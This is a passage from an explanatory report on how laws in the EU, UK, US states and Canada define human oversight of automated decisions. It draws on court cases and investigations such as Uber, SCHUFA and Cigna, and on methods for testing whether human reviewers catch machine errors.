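Together, the two articles require the human overseer to have authority, but neither mentions time or protection from reprisals. "Support" might cover both, or an employer might take it to mean a help desk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organizational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight, when it proves only that somebody holds the post.

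The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with authority have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux would call this a gate, since either person can prevent action by not confirming the match. If each person wrongly accepted 30% of false matches, independently of the other, both would accept only 9%. In practice, they look at the same two pictures and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

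The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, the rule doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed them (National Law Review). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

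### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

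Read literally, a ban on "solely" automated decisions requires only that a human be present, which is Green's complaint about such bans. It doesn't cover decisions made by a person who always agrees with the computer. The drafters chose "solely" despite their concern about automation bias. When the European Commission explained an early version of the rule in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

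Regulators have tried to fix this through guidance. In 2018 the EU's data-protection authorities, then called the Article 29 Working Party, stated that companies can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. A "token gesture" is not enough, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under this guidance, the rule depends on the reviewer's authority, but courts ultimately decide what "solely" means. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which full automation is allowed.

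The United Kingdom has put something like the regulators' guidance into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may issue regulations on what counts. It also lets organizations automate most significant decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can have a human intervene afterwards.

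In 2021 the British government consulted on deleting Article 22 from its version of the GDPR. Most respondents to the question objected, and many regarded human review as an important safeguard. The government kept the right to human review but relaxed the restriction on automating decisions. The objections therefore helped to preserve people's ability to appeal to a human, but not human involvement before an automated decision takes effect.

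California's privacy regulator has the most precise definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making apply from January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A business is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the regulator dropped that provision in 2025 after businesses objected.

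### The incentive to add a nominal human

Under a law that covers only fully automated decisions, adding a person to the process can remove a company's duties. In California, those duties include telling people about the technology beforehand, explaining its role on request and, in many cases, letting people opt out.

Suppose these duties cost a lender $1 per application and a reviewer earns $30 an hour. A proper ten-minute review costs $5, while a ten-second glance costs about 8 cents. A lender that follows the rules will probably pay the $1 and automate the decision. A lender that passes off a glance as a review saves 92 cents, but its applicants are worse off than if it had automated the decision openly, because they lose the notice and the chance to opt out and get nothing useful from the reviewer.

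Even modest enforcement could remove this incentive. California can fine a business roughly $2,600 per violation, so a one-in-2,500 chance of the full fine would, on average, cost the lender more than it saves. But a regulator would have to find out how long the reviewer spent and what she looked at, and may then settle for far less than the maximum.

The AI Act has a similar but narrower exemption. A system on its high-risk list can avoid the high-risk duties if it only does something like preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their software as an assistant to a human who decides. Systems that profile people, including many that score applicants, don't qualify for the exemption.

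An exemption of this kind can also do some good if regulators check that the human involvement is real, because some companies will then decide that a proper reviewer is worth paying for.

### Colorado puts the burden on the company

Colorado has made the way out of its AI law harder to use. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

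The new law applies when a machine's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, loan or similar matter. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, but the law can apply even when a human makes the decision. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) objected that this threshold is much lower than California's.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes for recruiters the detailed rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026. If an employer looks at a candidate's AI-generated score before or while deciding, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding studied substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. An employer can probably do this if the manager interviewed every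 candidate and read their work samples, but not if the manager just hired the top name on a ranked list.

An employer may also offer as evidence a decision that went against the machine's output. This makes sense because a reviewer who never disagrees may not be reviewing the output at all. But it could also tempt a company to collect a few overrides just to have them as evidence.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), someone who has received a bad outcome from a covered system can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, be able to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output", which prohibits rubber-stamping, whereas the AI Act only helps overseers stay aware of the temptation to do it. Under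 the adopted rules, the company must finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI.

The August draft of the rules also offered the reviewer something close to protection. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft required her, where feasible, to be independent of the person who made the original decision and not that person's subordinate. Without that independence, she could be overruling her own boss, which is risky for an employee even if her job description allows it.

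People affected by an automated decision may also learn little about its human review. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample letter to an employee denied a promotion. The letter tells her that two human reviewers looked at the automated decision and gives the main reasons for it, but doesn't tell her whether the reviewers could have changed it.

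The right to human review has large gaps. A company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", although the August draft presumed that review was due after severe and irreversible denials of basic needs (MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*). Many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt, and individuals can't sue (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC).

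Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase that businesses complained was undefined (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A court order in xAI's lawsuit has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

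### Rules for officials, doctors and delivery platforms

Some laws require a human in the loop and give no way to avoid the requirement. New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about benefits, rights or safety without "continued and operational" human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. At least one of them had to sign the agency's assessment of the system.

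The Act also had provisions against displacing state employees with automated systems, so it was meant to save jobs as well as prevent errors. Legislators amended it within months, and the amended version centres on a public inventory of agencies' tools and on employees' rights.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It ranks decisions by their effects, from level I (brief and reversible) to level IV (permanent). Decisions at levels I and II may be fully automated, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

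The rule that an official must make the final decision mainly requires presence, because an official who accepts every recommendation still meets it. But the directive also requires staff training. Before using a system, a department must publish an assessment based on a questionnaire with questions about whether people can override the system and whether the department will log overrides.

California's law on health insurance denials, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers can still let software approve treatment, so they need a clinician only for decisions that might hurt the patient.

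The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill after press reports that insurers were using algorithms to deny claims and that the insurers' doctors were signing off denials in bulk. The law puts a doctor in charge of these decisions, but it sets no minimum time for reading a file, even though one of the main complaints about the bulk denials was that doctors spent too little time on each one.

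The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, gives human overseers more support than any of these laws. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers and give these overseers the authority to override those decisions. The directive protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

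### The rules side by side

| Rule and type | Must the person understand the output? | Can she change it? | Must she have time? | Is she protected if she overrides? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (authority) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | National authorities, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, two-person check (authority) | Must be competent | Either person can block a match | Not stated | Not stated | The same authorities |
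| GDPR, Article 22 (presence in the text, authority in the guidance) | Under the guidance | Under the guidance | Not stated | No | Data-protection authorities |
| UK Act of 2025 (authority, but loosely defined) | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | Not stated | No | The data-protection regulator |
| California privacy rules (authority, as a way out of other duties) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No | The privacy agency and attorney general |
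| New York's Act, as signed in 2024 (authority) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Her job is, her overrides aren't | Mainly the agency, through its own assessment |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV (mainly presence) | Must be trained | Yes, she makes the final decision | Not stated | No | The department, through a published assessment |
| Colorado's review after a bad outcome (authority) | Yes | Yes | Not in the statute | Not in the statute | The attorney general, currently on hold |
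| California's clinician rule (mixed) | Must know the clinical issues | Yes, she makes the decision | Not stated | Partly, under another law | State insurance regulators |
| EU Platform Work Directive (authority) | Must be competent and trained | Yes | Partly, through "sufficient" staffing | Yes | National authorities |

Most of these laws address the reviewer's ability to understand and change the output, but only the Platform Work Directive does much to give reviewers time and protection. California's clinicians have partial protection because a separate law requires health plans to show that financial managers don't interfere with medical decisions.

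The GDPR has such a clause for data-protection officers, whom companies may not dismiss or penalize for doing their work, but it gives no similar protection to employees who overrule an algorithm. The Platform Work Directive probably does better because it is a labour law, and its drafters were used to considering how employers can punish workers who disagree.

Most of the authorities in the last column can demand records and impose penalties, but none of the laws requires them to test whether a typical reviewer would notice a wrong output. A company can often meet their requests for documents with a training certificate and a job description.

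### "Judgment" and "control" in weapons

Military rules are similarly ambiguous. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners have instead called for "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British group Article 36 promoted the phrase.

A commander can exercise judgment before an attack by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. If she can't call it back, she has no control after she releases it. "Control" suggests that somebody can still stop a particular strike, but people can disagree about how much that person must know for the control to be "meaningful".

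Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They have long disagreed over whether new rules should be legally binding. If they agree to require human "judgment" without specifying when a person must exercise it, a decision made hours before a strike could meet the requirement.

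### The case for simple presence rules

One advantage of presence rules over these more ambitious texts is that they are easy to understand. A Canadian department knows that a person must make the final decision at level III, whereas a Colorado company has to work out whether a review is "commercially reasonable", and an EU deployer has to guess what "necessary support" includes. Vague duties can also favour large companies, which can pay lawyers to produce convincing files.

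Presence rules are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can count signatures on denials of care as easily as attendants on a train. A regulator whose staff grows by two-fifths of an employee may achieve more with a modest rule it can enforce than with an excellent rule it can't enforce.

A signature also makes someone answerable. If a doctor signs a denial that no competent doctor would have made, the patient can name her in a complaint, and the medical board can take away her licence. That gives her a reason to read the file even if her employer would rather she didn't. A clerk with a daily quota has no such professional standing, and her signature may only make her a moral crumple zone. When the signer has little power, a rule that makes the company pay for the error is fairer and probably more effective.

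Requiring a person can also slow a harmful system down. At one minute each, 100,000 denials take one doctor nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work, but at one second each they take only 28 hours. The delay therefore depends on how long the doctor spends on each case, and a rule that only requires a person to be present lets the employer decide that.

Lawmakers could make some parts of real authority almost as easy to check as a human's presence. An inspector can check compliance with a cap on cases per hour and examine records of what happened to employees who overrode the machine. The Platform Work Directive shows that a ban on punishing good-faith overrides can be written in one sentence.

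## What records of human review show

A company that defends an automated decision by saying a person checked it may have to prove in court that the check happened. Uber had to do so in Amsterdam after it closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and they sued.

### Uber's risk team

Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final and gave three of them no details of what they had allegedly done. The drivers argued that Uber had dismissed them through a fully automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

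Uber argued that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, the company said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of an operational risk team then decided what to do. It said internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper this is a decent review, since the staff had the authority to decide and were supposed to use independent information.

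A lower court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested this one. The three scholars themselves thought the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found very little evidence of what the team had done. Uber hadn't explained how its staff in Krakow influenced the outcome. It also hadn't made clear their "qualifications and level of knowledge", according to the ruling as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary, adds that the case produced no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and whose accounts then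 depended on the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

That conclusion covered three of the drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened in that case. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, and it leaves a record that a court can check. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change her mind, so it is a fairly weak test of human oversight.

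The court didn't find that the Krakow staff had approved the software's results without looking. They may have studied every file carefully but kept poor notes. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognized its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review". It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers between 2018 and 2020. But Uber was best placed to produce records of the team's work, and its privacy notice had given the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

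Human review played a smaller part in the parallel case against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. The lower court had already found that Ola's computers classed some rides as invalid and automatically fined the drivers. On appeal, Ola also had to explain its "fraud probability scores" and its profiles of drivers' earnings. WageIndicator reports that the explanation had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision.

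The appeal court limited this right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and that people need an explanation then too. The driver who got an interview, for example, won no explanation. Metikoš preferred the broader approach that Austria's data-protection authority had taken in 2020, but Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since sided with the narrow one, calling it settled that the right depends on an automated decision under Article 22.

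The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning in court. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that, in a further ruling in October 2023, a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber because it had not fully complied. In a newer Dutch collective action, Stichting WIE International alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides in breach of Article 22.

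### When the score decides before the bank does

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in December 2023 without examining any reviewer's work. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan and sells it to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. The agency gave only a broad outline and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

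In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank employee had made the final decision on a loan, as the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* notes. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low credit score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether the customer gets credit. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the credit agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

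The employee's formal authority therefore didn't settle the matter. The court looked at the pattern of outcomes, which outsiders can establish more easily than how the employee made each decision. But a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may also have other reasons for each refusal, such as a low income, and German courts soon disagreed about how to tell whether the score was decisive.

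PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split among German courts over how to establish that a score was decisive. In April 2025 a court in Bayreuth presumed that it had been, because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific proof that the score had decided the individual case. They pointed out that the law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court where the dispute began ruled that SCHUFA must explain one customer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

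Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on October 21, 2026 that a customer has to show only that a company received her score and turned her down soon afterwards. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive (Hesse 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule, because the refusal follows the score as thunder follows lightning.

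SCHUFA still counted the day as a success. The Federal Court sent all four cases back to a lower court and gave people no general right to a detailed explanation before a score has harmed them. Hubrig criticizes this because people can't check a system until they have lost a loan or a flat because of it.

The presumption fixes the problem the drivers' lawyers faced in 2021, when the court accepted a company's untested account of what its own staff had done. An outsider can prove the order of events but rarely how long an employee thought about a file.

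### Doctors who sign in batches

American health insurers' records sometimes show how long the reviewer took. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reports internal figures on PxDx, a system that compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it and flags mismatches. A company doctor then signs the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

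That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit", and said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the training to judge it, but they could not have read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. Both points may be true, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill still loses money. The defence also implies that these were routine cases in which a doctor had little to add, which would make the doctor's signature mostly a formality. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action over PxDx go ahead.

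The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about pressure on staff more than speed. The software estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an article on the news site STAT, reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves practically no room for judgement.

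UnitedHealth says that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The company says it uses the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let them pursue those for breach of contract. The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed, and made no finding on how staff used the tool.

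The lawsuit's best-known figure is that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. According to the suit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases probably appeal most often, so this figure isn't the tool's error rate. Still, reviewers with real authority should have caught many of these denials before patients had to appeal.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

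Some government records show how often officials disagreed with a machine. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered the answers to a set of questions, the computer assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports from the scheme's early figures that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170.

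Niklas later attributed the low rate to clerks who had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors or believed that the computer was objective. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire and may raise the resulting risk level. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the computer's result in 95% of cases. According to a 2024 New York Times report on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk.

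In Catalonia's prisons, staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend, and its result can affect parole. In 2021, the newspaper La Vanguardia found that officials had departed from the tool's result in 3.2% of cases.

These low rates are consistent with rubber-stamping but don't prove it. If the machine is right in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer would change only 1%. Staff may also use their judgement before the score appears. A Spanish officer who thinks a woman is in danger can let that influence how he fills in the questionnaire, and a Polish clerk could do the same with an interview. VioGén's rate also leaves out some disagreement, because officers can raise a score but not lower it. The reasons Niklas gives are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 0.58% rate, because they explain why clerks might have let a profile stand even when they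 thought it was wrong.

A high override rate does not prove good review either. When Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, the recommended default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without a money bond. Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that judges overruled this default more often than not. They clearly had the power to overrule it, but the reform had little lasting effect on how many people they released.

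Newer investigations have looked at how review works in practice as well as at rates. In 2024 the charity Privacy International obtained documents on a British Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office said officials considered each recommendation individually. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using a system that identifies militants and said analysts must examine each target independently.

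### Staff who departed from faulty scores

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, happened to provide this information.

When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a computer has also given each report a score from 1 to 20, using public records such as earlier reports and time in jail. Reports with the highest scores are investigated by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

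For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs to its scores, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The workers had changed their behaviour when they started using the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

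The workers could check the score against the caller's description of what was happening to the child, which the score didn't take into account, and against the family's history, which they could look up themselves. A score of 4 for a family with a long record of serious reports would have looked odd to anyone who had just read that record.

The result has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have shown, regardless of whether it turned out to be right about the child. Staff who can spot a missing record may not notice a bias that runs through the whole model. The workers had screened calls without a computer before 2016, so later recruits may not have the same confidence.

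Other research on the same hotline suggests that the workers' independence mattered. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they had disagreed with the score about a third of the time. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the workers changed outcomes on a large scale, though not that they made the right decision about each child.

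Radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme have used similar freedom, with mixed results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers about 260,000 women whose scans radiologists read with AI support. The radiologists referred about 8,000 scans for further discussion even though the software had tagged them as normal, and doctors found 20 cancers among these women. The software could also prompt a radiologist to recheck a scan she had passed as normal, and these prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists' oversight was real, but they also changed their minds when the software gave them good reason to.

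### What the reviewers had to work with

Formal authority doesn't separate the good records from the bad ones, because nearly all these reviewers could change the result.

| Reviewer | Time | Information besides the machine's output | Room to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's risk team | Unknown | Other facts, according to its protocols; an interview in one case | Full, according to Uber |
| Cigna's doctors | 1.2 seconds on average | Medical files that they had no time to read | Full on paper |
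| UnitedHealth's care staff | Not reported | The patient's condition | Very little under the 1% target |
| Polish clerks | Little | An interview | Full on paper, but some feared their supervisors |
| Allegheny's call workers | Enough to take the call and look up records | The call and the family's history | Wide, with approval needed at the highest scores |
| German radiologists | Enough to read the scan | The scan itself | Wide |

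Independent information seems to matter most. Allegheny's workers and the radiologists studied the case as well as an assessment of it, so they could notice when the assessment didn't match the case. But the Polish clerks also met the people they were assessing and still changed very few results, so information isn't enough for staff who are short of time or worried about their supervisors.

Consequences also matter, though they are harder to compare. Allegheny's workers needed approval to depart from the highest scores, but they still did so. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022), workers there also reported pressure from the organization over how they used the tool. Real review is evidently possible under some pressure, but probably not under a target of 1%.

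This comparison can't show how much each factor contributes, because the jobs differ in too many ways. Journalists and courts also tend to look at reviews that somebody has complained about, so they may miss many reviewers who do routine work competently.

### Who asked for the reviewer

Hardly any of these reviewers seem to owe their jobs to a public campaign for human oversight. Cigna's doctors signed denials because many states require a doctor to make decisions about medical necessity, and Medicare has a similar rule for the plans UnitedHealth runs. In Poland and Spain, officials wrote the override into the procedure when they designed it. Spain set up VioGén after a 2004 law against gender violence. Women's organizations had fought for that law, but they had campaigned for protection rather than for an officer's power to correct a score.

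Allegheny's call workers and the German radiologists are closer to cases of habit, because they already did the job when their employers added a computer to it. They may have done better partly because they already had their own way of reaching a decision. But bank employees were also deciding on loans long before SCHUFA's score became so influential, so a long tradition doesn't guarantee independence.

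Legal caution is now creating more of these posts. If a bank doesn't want the score to count as decisive, PayTechLaw advises it to document a full assessment of each customer, which may include "documented human involvement". The bank could follow this advice by hiring people to study applications properly or by having someone tick a box.

Uber's risk team presumably existed to catch fraud, and Uber used it as a legal defence once the drivers sued. The drivers and their union made the clearest public demand in any of these cases. Uber said the drivers already had a human reviewer, but the drivers told the court that the company had given them no chance to explain their side or contest the decision.

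## How to test whether a reviewer has real authority

Uber told a court that human reviewers had checked its drivers' cases, but the judges had very few records to test this claim against. A regulator, union or employer who can visit the reviewer's office can learn much more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An inspector can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button, or run an experiment to see whether the reviewer catches errors and acts on them.

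Checklists are cheap, but an organization can pass one without making anybody safer. Experiments give better evidence, but they require people trained in research methods, and the results may not apply in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist, then running experiments where it leaves doubt.

### Five questions for a checklist

A checklist works better if it covers what happens in practice as well as what is in the job description. These questions are based on the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, and an inspector can answer them by looking something up or trying it out.

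| Question | How to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the process finish without her? | Look at days when she was ill or had a backlog | The system approved cases after a time limit |
| What does she see beyond the machine's output? | Hide the output and ask her to decide some cases | She has nothing to go on |
| How long does she have? | Compare her usual time per case with the time a careful colleague needs | She takes seconds over a file that needs minutes |
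| What happens to her after an override? | Compare the appraisals and bonuses of staff who override often and rarely | Good-faith overrides cost her money or a reprimand |
| Do her overrides take effect? | Follow a sample of them to the final outcome | Somebody reverses them, or nobody acts on them |

The first question isn't decisive, since Ben has a working stop button on a train that can run without him.

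*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. An inspector can then see how often a reviewer disagreed with the machine and how often she changed her judgment to match it.

Written rules don't reliably show whether a reviewer can override the system in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some managers at Polish job centres discouraged or banned the overrides that the rules allowed.

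The EDPS also describes a clear failure on the fifth question. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

If two people share the job, the inspector should also ask which of them has to act. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system and found a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other.

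A reviewer who does badly on any of the last four questions probably lacks real authority. One who does well on all five can correct errors but may still not notice them.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest number to get from an organization's records, but it can't show whether a reviewer notices errors. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. Reviewer B changes the same number of decisions but picks them at random, so both reviewers have the same override rate.

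| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 500 | 300 | About 20 |
| Correct decisions reversed, out of 9,500 | 95 | About 375 |
| Total changes | 395 | 395 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 295 | About 855 |

A removes about two-fifths of the wrong decisions, while B leaves many more wrong decisions than the machine made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. That comparison wouldn't expose B, because an override rate of 3.95% looks reasonable for a machine that is wrong 5% of the time.

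The same paper states that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but this holds only if the operator has seen enough cases. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and the operator has seen 200, there is an 82% chance that none of those 200 was wrong.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose a better measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

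d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(1%) is −2.33, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. B rejects 3.95% of wrong outputs and the same share of correct ones, so its d′ is zero.

Sensitivity, which d′ measures, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker separate it from response bias, which is how readily someone objects given the same evidence. Suppose A's manager promises that nobody will blame her for a needless override, and her false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. If her d′ stays the same, her hit rate rises to about 82%. She catches about 112 more errors but wrongly reverses 380 more correct decisions. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless reversal.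 A missed fire on a train surely does, but a missed error in a parking permit decision probably doesn't.

So a high d′ doesn't guarantee a useful reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that oversee other AI, uses the example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 2.1, not far below A's. On our 10,000 decisions, such a reviewer would catch 495 errors and reverse 5,510 correct decisions.

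### Planting errors

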